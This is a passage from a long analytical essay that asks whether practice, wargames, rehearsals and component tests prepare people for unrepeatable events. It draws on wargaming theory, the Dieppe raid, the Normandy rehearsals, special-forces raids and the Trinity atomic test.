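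The best-known statement of the view is US president Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." According to the Eisenhower Library, he made it on 14 November 1957 in a speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve, which he had created through *Executive Order 10660* (1956) to train people from business and government to serve in an emergency. He said he had heard the remark long ago in the Army. In a 1950 letter, reprinted in Planet Planning's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), he credited a version of it to "a very successful soldier".

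He introduced it with a story, which Chemjobber's *Quote of the day from Ike* (2015) transcribes. Before the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth, Kansas, set its exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Some young reformers thought this silly and brought in maps of places where an American army might fight, such as Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, the American army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

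Eisenhower concluded that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the first step when one arrives is to throw out the plans and start again, which people can't do intelligently unless they have been planning. The story supports only part of this. It shows that the reformers guessed badly, but it doesn't show that officers who had studied Gettysburg did as well in Champagne as they would have with the old maps.

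### Experience without the event

Perla and McGrady (2011) argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that a good game gives its players "synthetic experience", which affects them more like a real event than like a book or briefing. Both designed games at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute.

Perla and McGrady's explanation starts with how people read stories. A reader briefly believes everything on the page, and a slower mental process then sorts fact from fiction. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president, although they already knew he was. A wargame player is more involved in the story than a reader, because the player has to make decisions, defend them to other people and deal with the results in the next turn. Perla and McGrady think this makes the events feel more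 real and the lessons last longer.

They admit that the Washington experiment "doesn't prove much". They also report that people check a story more carefully when they might have to act on it. This is in tension with the theory, because it could make players more sceptical than readers.

They have better evidence that stories affect what leaders care about. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, and it reportedly alarmed him more than anything from official sources. The White House ran a wargame on the subject at about the same time, and he then asked Congress for an extra $294 million for counterterrorism. But a leader can take a threat more seriously without becoming better at handling it.

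Perla and McGrady's boldest claim is that games can prepare leaders for a crisis whether or not it resembles the one they played. Their main example is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. As a counterexample, they cite a game the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran in July 2004 about a hurricane striking New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, and the game did not seem to have helped the agency respond. Predicting a crisis well is evidently not enough to prepare people for it.

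Games tend to omit embarrassing failures by the players' own side. Perla and McGrady call this omission "the sanitary fantasy". Their examples of events that designers would rather not imagine include the confused federal response to Katrina and the abuse of prisoners by American guards at Abu Ghraib. They doubt that any game about the Iraq war could have been realistic without something like that abuse, yet few designers would have thought to include it, or wanted to.

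### What kind of knowledge a game yields

Robert Rubel, who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that comes from games "indicative" in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). A game can show what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects. An engineer with good measurements can be very confident that a bridge will stand, but the result of a game depends on what the enemy chooses to do and on matters that nobody understands well enough to put into rules.

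Rubel still gives prediction some role. He counts knowledge as valid if it helps people solve problems, so it must tell them something about the likely effects of their decisions. The value of practice therefore depends partly on the model's fidelity, because a crew that practises on a badly wrong model learns to do things that won't work.

Games are most reliable about the real rules and shortages that players bring to them, even though the enemy is imaginary. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally instead of expecting it to arrive. Another game showed that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault.

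Other results can easily mislead. Players take more risks than real commanders do, because nobody dies and there is no tomorrow to save forces for. In Cold War games they often lost amphibious groups that they had left in exposed positions. Chance can also distort the outcome. Rubel describes a game in which a small fleet crushed a larger one after rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The odds of that are

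$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or about 3 in 10,000. If people played the game a thousand times they could see that this was a fluke, but they play most wargames only once.

In many games, umpires decide what happens, and they may choose events that lead to a situation the sponsor wants the players to face. Such a game can expose flaws in a plan but can't show who would win.

Rubel watched several of these faults combine in a large naval game in 2000. The American side had to act fast to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. The American forces struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the official conclusion was that computer networks had proved valuable by speeding up command. Rubel thought the game could not support this conclusion, because its national leadership was so unrealistic.

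People can also ignore a valid warning from a game, as Japanese planners did before Midway in 1942 when they passed over a question about an American ambush. Rubel calls these unwelcome results "whispers". He suggests that somebody with no stake in the plan should analyse the game and report directly to the head of the organisation, before the staff can soften the findings.

### Why planners need a second mind

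The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop games about nuclear crises, thought they had one advantage that no analysis could match. In a 1987 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), he wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". For example, a general who assumes that a marsh is impassable will not list an attack through it, but an opponent who grew up near a marsh may attack that way.

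This argument shows only that planners need another person, and that person could read the plan and comment on it without playing a game. A game gives that person a reason to look for the plan's weaknesses, because they are trying to win. The planners then have to respond to any surprising move instead of explaining why it is unlikely.

How much the second person helps depends on how differently that person thinks. Suppose a planner overlooks 40 of 100 possible flaws. An opponent with unrelated blind spots, who also overlooks 40% of flaws, would miss 16 of those 40. An opponent from the planner's own staff college might miss 32. Playing more rounds against that opponent would reveal few of those 32, just as running a simulator for longer can't reveal a flaw it doesn't represent. Perla and McGrady warn that even expert teams playing the enemy are "slaves to their own worldviews".

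Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported a survey of several hundred officials who had taken part. They found exchanging roles most useful, for example when a military officer had to play a civilian. A Horse of Peas (2007), a blog about gaming, also quotes his warning that the most important prediction comes before play begins, when the designer chooses the situation the players will face. Having more than one person play does not correct a bad choice of situation.

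### The premortem

A *premortem* takes far fewer resources than a wargame and needs no umpires or opponent. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Team members assume that their project has already failed and come up with plausible reasons, instead of asking the usual question of what might go wrong.

This mainly helps with flaws that somebody has noticed but not mentioned. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein handed out an agenda and asked for comments. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events, but nobody spoke. Once everyone has to explain a failure, pointing out a flaw no longer looks disloyal. Schelling's problem remains if nobody in the room has thought of the flaw.

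Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that people are 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes when they imagine that the event has already happened. Veinott and colleagues (2010) later tested the premortem itself, in an experiment that Collins summarises in *The premortem*. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu, using one of five approaches. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

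These results are encouraging, but the second experiment measured how the students felt about a plan that nobody carried out. Their lower confidence is an improvement only if they had been overconfident before.

### Could any failure count against it?

The claim that practice prepares people is harder to disprove than Halley's prediction, which would have failed if the comet had not come back. If a crew copes with an emergency, its trainers can credit the practice, and if it doesn't, they can say that an untrained crew would have done worse. The helicopter pilot in the bin Laden raid may have avoided a worse crash because of his training, but nobody knows how a pilot without it would have done.

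Practice can also teach the wrong lesson, and a mistake can do more harm in a vivid game than in a dull report. Edward Parson, who studied games about environmental policy, pointed out that using a game to instruct decision makers presumes that its designers have built in something true and important. In *Dark Winter*, a June 2001 game about a smallpox attack, the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, a figure Perla and McGrady consider far too high. The former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, described the players' "shock, stress, and horror" to Congress, and designers of other exercises later applied some of the game's assumptions to different diseases.

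Flawed training in physical skills can cause immediate harm. In November 2001 an American Airlines jet lost its tail fin shortly after leaving New York, and 265 people died. The co-pilot had responded to turbulence from another aircraft by swinging the rudder hard from side to side, which overloaded the fin. US investigators concluded that the airline's training had contributed. A simulator exercise had exaggerated the danger of such turbulence and may have encouraged pilots to respond too aggressively.

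Defenders of the view can answer that it can be tested by comparing people who have practised with people who haven't. The Vietnam War provided a rough comparison. Up to 1968, US Navy pilots shot down between two and three enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. The Navy then set up the Topgun school, where crews practised against instructors who imitated enemy pilots. When heavy air fighting resumed in 1972, the Navy's ratio rose to about twelve to one, while the Air Force, which had not yet made a similar change, stayed at around two to one. The numbers of aircraft were small, and the two services differed in equipment and missions, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, if the Navy's ratio had not risen, that would have counted against the school.

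Wargamers can make more controlled comparisons by running simple games many times. Rubel notes that researchers have done this to compare ways of organising command, and that it produces valid statistical data. Large games with senior officials are too expensive to repeat like this, and the same event wouldn't surprise the same officials a second time.

Another test is to count how many of the faults in a real operation had already come up in rehearsal, as the computer alarms during the Apollo 11 landing had. A high count is good news, but it mostly shows how well the instructors predicted what would go wrong.

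The claim that practice helps people with events that nobody predicted needs a stricter test. Instructors could keep a few faults out of the training, then introduce them to trained and untrained groups in a simulator. If the trained group did better only on the faults it had practised, the value of practice would depend on the instructors' foresight. Even this test would be incomplete, because the instructors would have thought of the faults they held back.

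## Does rehearsing a whole operation carry over to the real one?

On 19 August 1942 Allied troops, most of them Canadian, attacked the German-held port of Dieppe in northern France. Much of the force had rehearsed the landing twice at full scale. According to the British Admiralty's staff history, *Raid on Dieppe (Naval Operations)* (1959), 3,625 of the 6,088 men who sailed (60%) died, came home wounded or became prisoners. The share was higher among men who reached the shore, because some 850 of the Canadians never landed.

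Less than two years later, after much more practice, the Allies landed in Normandy and stayed. Both operations left detailed records of the rehearsals and the fighting, so we can see what carried over.

### Two rehearsals for Dieppe

The plan was to seize Dieppe for a day, wreck its defences, radar station and nearby airfield, and leave. Troops would land on either side of the town, and half an hour later infantry and tanks would attack the beach in front of it.

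The first full rehearsal, Exercise Yukon, took place on 11–12 June near Bridport in Dorset, on a coast resembling the one around Dieppe. It went badly. *At the War's Turning-Point, 1942*, a chapter of the Canadian Army's official summary of the war by the historian C. P. Stacey, reports that units came ashore miles from their proper beaches and that the tank landing craft arrived over an hour late. Lord Louis Mountbatten, who ran Britain's raiding programme as Chief of Combined Operations, postponed the raid and ordered a second rehearsal, which took place on 22–24 June and went much better.

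The rehearsals therefore partly worked. On the day, the infantry reached the main beach within a minute or two of the planned time, and the first nine tanks were 10 to 15 minutes late, a great improvement on Yukon. But according to *The Raid on Dieppe, 19 August 1942*, a chapter of Stacey's longer official history, the attack on the main beaches failed in the first minute or two after the infantry landed. The naval and air bombardment had stopped, the tanks had not arrived, and the defenders recovered and swept the beach with fire. The exercise at Bridport could show how late the tanks were but not how much the delay mattered, because nobody there was firing at the infantry.

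The lack of defenders also hid a worse mistake. The original plan included heavy bombing of the town, but the commanders dropped it on 5 June, six days before Yukon. The air commander could not promise accuracy at night, and the army commander feared that rubble would block the streets to his tanks. This left the attackers with little more than destroyers' 4-inch guns, light bombers and fighters. A landing on an undefended beach goes equally well with or without heavy bombing, so the planners could not have learned from either rehearsal that they had given up too much.

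More realism would have helped only where the planners knew what to copy. Air photographs had given them excellent maps of the pillboxes. But the maps did not show what weapons the pillboxes held, or that anti-tank and other guns covered the beach, so a replica based on the maps would have left the guns out.

The practice beaches also lacked Dieppe's large stones and had no town behind them. In rehearsals, the tanks usually drove a few miles across open country after landing. At Dieppe, 29 tanks left their landing craft, two sank, and 15 of the 27 that landed crossed the sea wall. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Dieppe the Beaches of Hell* therefore seems to go too far in describing the beach as totally unsuitable for tanks because its stones were chert, a very hard rock. The planners had expected the tanks to have trouble gripping and fitted some with a device that laid a path in front of them.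 No tank got past the seafront promenade, mainly because concrete barriers closed off the streets behind it. A practice beach with similar stones would have shown the planners how tanks got stuck, but they also needed a copy of the town.

The raid also differed somewhat from the operation the troops had practised. Bad weather led the navy to cancel it in early July, and the force dispersed. When the commanders revived it, they replaced the paratroops with commandos and sent some units across the Channel in small craft instead of ships. To keep the raid secret, they told the men about it only on 18 August, hours before sailing, and the force never rehearsed the new version as a whole.

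No. 4 Commando practised its part of the Dieppe raid repeatedly on the Dorset coast. It destroyed the gun battery west of Dieppe and got nearly everyone home. No. 3 Commando had a similar task to the east, but its boats ran into a German convoy during the night and most of its men never landed, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results.

The withdrawal supports the view that practice prepares people for events that differ from the plan. The orders set out thirteen stages, but these were useless by mid-morning. The naval commander, Captain John Hughes-Hallett, devised and carried out an entirely different scheme under fire. He avoided plain-language radio messages because the Germans were listening. The Admiralty doubts that anyone could have got away without the smoke screen. Even so, the boats brought off fewer than 400 men from the main beaches.

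### Did anyone need the raid to learn its lessons?

The 1942 raid on Dieppe was also a trial for the invasion of France. Mountbatten wanted a large raid that would give the Allies "the priceless secret of victory" (quoted in Boone, 2003, *Dieppe 1942*), and he defended its value until his death in 1979. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, told the House of Commons that he had regarded it as an "indispensable preliminary" to full-scale operations. Veterans Affairs Canada still credits the lessons of Dieppe with saving countless lives on D-Day, 6 June 1944.

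The official report, published within the armed forces two months after the raid, concluded above all that troops landing on a defended coast need overwhelming fire support. It also recommended permanent naval assault forces that would train with the army, plans flexible enough to exploit success, better communications, and attacks around the sides of a strong position.

Frederickson, a Canadian Army officer, argues in *Operation JUBILEE* (2012) that the supposed lessons of the Dieppe raid were not real lessons, because they were all either already known or obvious. The US Navy had published a manual on landing operations in 1938, four years before the raid. The planners could probably have obtained it, though nobody knows whether they did. Frederickson thinks people claimed afterwards that the raid had taught lessons to justify the deaths and perhaps to deflect blame.

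Some of the evidence supports him. The official report admitted that not all its lessons were new. In *Dieppe*, the chapter of his history that assesses the raid, Stacey notes that Hughes-Hallett had already concluded from the training in the Isle of Wight that permanent naval forces were needed. A rehearsal had produced the most important naval lesson before the raid. Mountbatten's own testimony also deserves some caution. According to Legion Magazine, Churchill wrote privately while preparing his history of the war that the frontal attack seemed to break accepted principles. Mountbatten protested and rewrote the draft, and the published version contained almost no criticism.

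But a lesson can be in a manual without commanders acting on it. Stacey's best evidence of this is two plans that British and American commanders drew up in the summer of 1942 for larger landings in France. One, which General Eisenhower and others signed less than three weeks before Dieppe, relied on surprise and did not mention naval or air bombardment to support the assault. After the raid, Stacey writes, nobody proposed attacking this way again. The plan for Normandy included five battleships, 19 cruisers and more than 11,000 tons of bombs in twenty-four hours.

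Some equipment also traces back to the raid. A tank designer who had sailed with the Canadians asked his staff how engineers might destroy obstacles without leaving cover. Eight days after the raid, Lieutenant J. J. Denovan, a Canadian officer, had drawings of an armoured vehicle for the job. Engineers used such vehicles in Normandy.

The Dieppe raid probably did more to persuade commanders than to inform them. Stacey thinks Hughes-Hallett's recommendation might have been forgotten if the raid had not reinforced it. Trials are more persuasive than rehearsals because people can dismiss a poor exercise as only an exercise. This does not make the raid indispensable, since some of the Allied landings in North Africa, Sicily, Italy and the Pacific before June 1944 would have taught the same things. However, none of those landings was against the fortified coast of north-west Europe.

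An enemy also learns from a trial against it. The Germans captured most of the plan for the Dieppe raid, translated it and sent it to their staffs. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, their commander in the west, warned that the Allies would do things differently next time. An opponent who adapts in this way is hard to model, and a rehearsal in Dorset would have taught the Germans much less. In this case, the conclusion they drew helped the Allies. Dieppe strengthened Hitler's belief that he could stop an invasion at the water's edge, and in Normandy his defences had little depth behind the beaches.

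### Practising for Normandy

The Americans started with small teams. In 1943 their army set up an Assault Training Center around Woolacombe in north Devon, where the wide sands and surf were like those the troops would meet in France. Before it opened, its staff held a conference on landing assaults. The Admiralty lists among the speakers two leaders of the Dieppe raid, Hughes-Hallett and the troops' commander, Major General Roberts, so the people designing the training heard about the raid first-hand.

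At the Center, instructors organised infantry into teams of about 30, enough to fill one landing craft. Each team had its own riflemen, wire cutters, flamethrower, rocket launchers and explosives, so it could attack a pillbox without waiting for anyone else. The teams practised with live ammunition on concrete copies of German defences. They experienced real noise, smoke and explosions, but nobody was shooting to kill them.

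British scientists feared that patches of peat and clay beneath the Normandy sand would trap vehicles. At the end of 1943 two swimmers landed there by night and brought back samples. The army then drove vehicles over a beach at Brancaster in Norfolk, which had similar soft patches, and tested a tank that unrolled matting in front of itself. This tested only one component of the landing, and it didn't need a simulated enemy because the enemy's actions don't affect whether clay can support a tank.

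The largest exercises took place at Slapton Sands in south Devon. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes there by the end of 1943 so that ships could fire live shells at the shore. Slapton has a lagoon behind its beach, much as Utah Beach, the westernmost landing area in Normandy, had flooded fields. In exercises from January 1944, the Americans practised the whole sequence of moving to the ports, loading ships, crossing the water, landing and bringing supplies over the beach.

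### Exercise Tiger

Exercise Tiger was the full rehearsal for the Utah Beach landing. On the morning of 27 April, the admiral in charge delayed the landing by an hour, but some landing craft did not get the message and landed at the original time. Whether shells from the bombardment then killed men on the beach is still disputed.

The disaster came the following night. Eight large landing ships full of soldiers and vehicles were crossing Lyme Bay with one small warship as escort. A destroyer that should have joined them was in port after a collision, and nobody replaced it in time. British observers detected German torpedo boats and sent a warning by radio. The landing ships did not receive it, because an error in their orders had put them on a different frequency from their escort and the naval headquarters on shore.

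Nine German boats attacked, sinking two landing ships and badly damaging a third. The usual official count is 749 dead: 551 soldiers and 198 sailors. Many drowned because nobody had shown them how to wear their lifebelts. They had fastened the belts around their waists instead of under their arms, and their heavy packs tipped them face down in the water.

After the rehearsal at Slapton, the navy put ships and escorts on common frequencies, the army taught soldiers to use lifebelts, and planners arranged for small craft to pick up survivors during the invasion. These were simple fixes for faults that planners could have found by reviewing the plans on paper or testing lifebelts in a swimming pool. The official report on the Dieppe raid, written two months after it, had already advised testing communications in rehearsals. The Slapton rehearsal exposed the communications fault only because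 a real enemy attacked.

When the 4th Infantry Division landed on Utah on 6 June, it suffered 197 casualties, far fewer than the number who had died in Exercise Tiger. The difference can't be treated as lives saved by Tiger, because Utah was weakly defended and the landing benefited from surprise, bombing and a much stronger naval escort.

Exercise Fabius followed in early May, rehearsing the landings on the other four beaches and the arrival of reinforcements. Some 25,000 men practised at Slapton for Omaha, the other American beach. The exercise came too late for major changes to the plan. When the wind strengthened, commanders cut part of it short to avoid damaging landing craft they would soon need, so crews got less practice in the rough seas they were about to meet.

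### What carried over on 6 June

The parts that depended mainly on the Allies' own organisation carried over best. More than 130,000 troops crossed the Channel by sea on the first day, after moving through camps and ports used in the exercises. The system also coped with a day's delay for bad weather, which came when some ships had already sailed.

Teams that had trained together also did well. The navy kept the Dieppe landing force together as Force J, which trained for months with the 3rd Canadian Division before landing it in Normandy. Stacey credits this long association with much of their success.

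The amphibious tanks were the worst failure. Each was an ordinary Sherman tank surrounded by a canvas screen that the crew raised to make it float. The hull hung below the surface, and only about a metre of canvas kept out the sea. The tanks were supposed to reach the beach a few minutes before the infantry, which would have solved the problem seen at Dieppe, where the tanks arrived late.

The amphibious tank crews had practised mostly in sheltered water. Exercise Smash had shown the danger in April, when the sea turned rough off the Dorset coast, several tanks sank and six men drowned. Huband counts that exercise with Dieppe and Tiger among the tragedies that taught the Allies lessons for the invasion. Planners kept the tanks, and at Omaha they left officers on the spot to decide whether the water was calm enough to launch them.

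The waves off Omaha were commonly about a metre high, and some reached nearly two. On the eastern half of the beach, officers launched 29 tanks more than five kilometres from shore, and 27 sank. On the western half, officers with similar training saw the same sea and decided not to launch. Their landing craft carried all 32 tanks to the shore, where some were lost to German guns. At Utah, where the water was more sheltered and the launch point was closer to shore, 28 of 32 tanks arrived. The other four went down with a landing craft that struck a mine.

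The amphibious tank therefore worked within the conditions people had tested it in. But nobody could choose the weather on the day, and the two groups of officers had to guess how far beyond their experience they could safely go. More practice in rough water would have helped them judge this, but at the risk of more drownings like those in April.

Much else went wrong at Omaha. Bomber crews aiming through cloud delayed their release to avoid hitting the landing craft, and their bombs fell behind the defences. Intelligence had failed to establish that a stronger German division held part of the coast, much as it had missed the guns at Dieppe. Currents and smoke scattered the landing craft, so many of the trained teams came ashore in the wrong place or lost their leaders. Engineers had practised blowing gaps in the beach obstacles, but under fire they opened only about six of the 16 planned,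 and some 40% of the engineers became casualties.

The troops got off Omaha beach mostly by improvising. Small groups led by any available officer or sergeant climbed the bluffs between the defended exits, while destroyers came dangerously close to shore to shell the German positions. At Utah, too, the first troops landed in the wrong place, about two kilometres from their planned site. Brigadier General Theodore Roosevelt Jr. found the defences there weaker and had the following waves land there as well.

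The rehearsals may well have helped, since men who know their weapons and the purpose of the operation are better placed to improvise, but there was no untrained division for comparison. Some of the troops at Omaha had also fought in North Africa and Sicily, so they had learned from real landings as well as from exercises. And the Allies had reserves, heavy naval guns and several beaches, so unlike the force at Dieppe, they could still succeed if one part of the plan went badly wrong.

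### Hostage rescues, captures and an underground target

A smaller operation has less room for such failures. On 24 April 1980 the United States tried to rescue its hostages in Tehran. Eight helicopters set out to meet transport aircraft at a desert landing site called Desert One. Two never arrived, one after a warning of a cracked rotor blade and the other after turning back in a dust cloud. A third broke down at the site, leaving five when the plan needed at least six. The commanders called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight men died.

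The official review led by Admiral James Holloway found that the units had trained mostly in separate places and never rehearsed the whole operation together. They had practised the desert meeting with only two transport aircraft and four helicopters. The review suggested that this was why the arrangements at Desert One were weak. Some people there did not know who was in charge. A full rehearsal would probably have revealed that confusion, but in an American desert it might not have produced the dust.

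The troops who killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad in 2011 had practised together on an imperfect replica of the compound. The mission survived a helicopter crash because the men continued the assault on foot and a reserve helicopter picked them up. Planners had guarded against undiscovered flaws by bringing spare aircraft, which the Tehran mission had too few of.

US forces also trained on a replica before they seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. President Trump said afterwards that they had built a house identical to the one they would enter. Defenders hit one of the helicopters, but it kept flying, and no American died.

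These successes make replicas look more reliable than they are, because governments publicise raids that work and can keep quiet about those they cancel or abandon. A less familiar case is the 1970 raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam, which American troops rehearsed some 170 times on a full-size copy in Florida. When one helicopter landed at the wrong compound, the others switched smoothly to an alternative plan they had practised. They took the camp without losing a man, but it held no prisoners because the North Vietnamese had moved them months earlier.

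American forces could not rehearse the most important part of their attack on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Specialists had studied the site for about 15 years before American aircraft dropped twelve of their largest bunker-busting bombs on it in June 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that modelling the weapon had at one time used more supercomputer time than any other work in the country. The designers had also dropped real bombs on test targets to check their calculations of how the weapon would penetrate rock and concrete.

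Caine reported that the bombs went where planners had aimed them, down two ventilation shafts, but the damage underground was harder to establish. Trump said that the strikes had obliterated the Iranian programme. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. International inspectors could not enter the plant in the months after the strike, so nobody could compare the predicted damage with the actual damage to the halls.

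## Can tests of the parts stand in for a test of the whole?

The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was the first of its design ever exploded. Three days later the United States dropped a different design on Nagasaki, which it had first tested in the New Mexico desert. The Los Alamos laboratory designed both bombs, and its scientists were willing to rely on component tests for the first but not for the second.

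### Why only one bomb had a full test

The Hiroshima bomb, Little Boy, used a gun to fire one piece of uranium at another. Neither piece could explode until the two came together. The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2020) reports in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* that the laboratory rigorously tested every component. The closest it came to a test of the whole was a series of experiments with an apparatus called the Dragon, which let an explosive chain reaction begin and die away within a fraction of a second. Scientists could check separately whether the gun would bring the pieces together and whether the uranium would then react.

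Carr's conclusion that success was a mathematical certainty is too strong, since the single success at Hiroshima would be unsurprising even if the design failed one time in ten. The scientists also had little choice but to skip a full test. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), there was only enough uranium for one such bomb, so a test would have used it up.

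Los Alamos had planned to use a gun design for plutonium too. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found that some of the atoms in the plutonium split spontaneously, which would set off the chain reaction before the two pieces fully came together. Measuring one material had revealed a fatal flaw in the design a year before there was a plutonium bomb to test.

The alternative was implosion, in which conventional explosives surround the plutonium and squeeze it from all sides at once. Every detonator and block of explosive could pass its own test, and the bomb could still fail if they didn't act together almost perfectly. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) quotes two reasons for a full test given by Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed it. The first was the "enormous step" from the experiments and theory to a working bomb. The second was that if the first bomb failed over Japan, the enemy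 would no longer be surprised by the weapon and might gain the plutonium.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was reluctant to spend scarce plutonium on a test. According to the US Department of Energy's *Trinity Test Site*, he agreed in January 1944 on condition that the plutonium could be recovered if the test failed. The laboratory ordered a 214-ton steel vessel, called Jumbo, to contain the conventional blast if there was no nuclear explosion. The test could then have been repeated. By March 1945 plutonium was arriving faster and confidence had risen, so Jumbo was not used.

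### Calculating an explosion nobody had seen

With so little plutonium to experiment on, Los Alamos depended heavily on calculation. Its first computers were people, mostly women, using mechanical desk calculators. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how they divided each problem into small steps, worked on several at once and did the more important calculations twice.

By late 1943 this group was struggling with calculations for the gun-type bombs, so the laboratory ordered IBM punched-card machines, which were designed for accounting. When the machines arrived in April 1944, the laboratory used them mainly for implosion, which required too much arithmetic to do by hand. A deck of cards recorded the state of the simulated bomb, and each pass through the machines advanced it by one small step in time. As a check, the physicist Richard Feynman raced the machines against the human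 computers, who kept up for a couple of days and then tired, according to Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*.

The machines made mistakes too, partly because desert dust jammed their electrical switches. There was no time to repeat whole problems, so the mathematicians had chosen a method that would work despite small errors, and the operators corrected only the larger ones. At first they completed less than one problem a month. Then Feynman got permission to tell them what the work was for. They found a way to run up to three problems at once, using cards of different colours, and completed 12 between April and July 1945.

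Lewis credits the simulations with helping to rule out the design the laboratory had favoured until late 1944, because an uneven implosion might have ruined it. Their results also favoured the design the laboratory built instead. Choosing between designs is easier than predicting exactly what one will do, since an error that affects both equally does not change which is better. The scientists had nothing against which to check their calculations of the explosion's size, unlike their successors who maintain weapons without exploding them.

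### Rehearsing the measurements

The full test, called Trinity, was planned for July 1945. On 7 May the team stacked about 100 tons of TNT on a wooden tower at the site and set it off. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, an official history, explains that little was known about blasts larger than a few tons, so the team needed this one to calibrate its instruments. The blast was also a rehearsal for the team. The physicist Richard Tolman (1945) wrote in *Report on First Trinity Test* that its purpose was to try out the methods of observation and the administrative procedures.

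It exposed faults in both. A stray electrical signal set off the TNT a quarter of a second early, and the team lost some data. Afterwards the team set a date after which nobody could add equipment to the site without an exceptionally good reason, which left time for practice runs and reduced the risk of damaged connections.

The TNT rehearsal was a good test of the instruments but a poor guide to fallout. The team had threaded tubes of radioactive liquid through the TNT to see where it would go, and the doctor in charge of radiation safety estimated that 98% of it rose into the sky. The nuclear explosion was some 200 times larger, and its fireball also drew in hundreds of tons of earth. Radioactive material stuck to the dirt and came down with it, and fallout burned the hides of cattle grazing downwind.

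### The last days before Trinity

On 13 July the crew assembling the bomb found that its two main parts no longer fitted together, although machinists had made both very precisely. The plutonium had expanded from the heat it generates. After the crew left the parts touching for a minute or two, their temperatures evened out and one slid into the other. Neither part was faulty on its own, and the problem appeared only when the crew put them together, but finding it did not require a nuclear explosion.

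The next day, back at Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Creutz fired a full-scale copy of the bomb without any plutonium. The first analysis indicated that the implosion had been too weak and that Trinity would fail. George Kistiakowsky, who was in charge of the explosives, bet the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, a month's salary against ten dollars that they would work.

Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, went through the data from the Creutz test overnight. He found that his colleagues had misinterpreted them, according to the National Park Service's *Battleship Bunker Creutz Test*. Kistiakowsky later recalled Bethe's finding that even a perfect implosion would have produced the same readings. If so, the readings could not have distinguished a good bomb from a bad one. Component tests are real trials, but people still need a theory to interpret the readings, and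 in this case the theory was wrong.

The Trinity test took place at about 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945, and the bomb worked. Estimates of its yield (the energy released, measured in tons of TNT) had varied very widely beforehand, and scientists not directly involved had set up a betting pool on the figure.

| Estimate | Yield (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|
| Norman Ramsey, physicist | 0 |
| Robert Oppenheimer, director | 200 |
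| Most probable yield, set on 10 July | 4,000 |
| Isidor Rabi, consultant | 18,000 |
| Edward Teller, physicist | 45,000 |
| Official measurement | 21,000 |
| Reassessment published in 2021 | 24,800 ± 2,000 |

Rabi won, but according to Atomic Archive he chose his number only because all the low ones had been taken. The official measurement was about five times the yield planners thought most probable, and slightly above the 20,000 tons for which they had made safety provisions. Using calculations and component tests, the designers had built a bomb that worked the first time, but they had remained very unsure how powerful it would be. For an unrepeatable decision, a model may be good enough to predict whether something will work but not how large its effect will be.

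### A question that no trial could safely answer

In 1942 Teller had raised a much worse possibility. A fission bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, release more heat and set off their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer was concerned enough to cross the country by train to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton called it "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk it.

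Trial and error couldn't be used to find out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, since nobody would have survived an error to learn from it. Bethe estimated that ignition was extremely unlikely. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The scientists therefore relied on theory when they went ahead with Trinity.

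The fullest version of the argument came a year later, in a secret report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. A nuclear reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from the reaction than it loses, so the three compared the two.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimated the energy that nuclear reactions in the air would produce. Its most pessimistic version assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they collided, that each reaction released the most energy any likely reaction could, and that all of this energy stayed where it could keep the reactions going. Energy was lost mainly because hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Even with the overestimate, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

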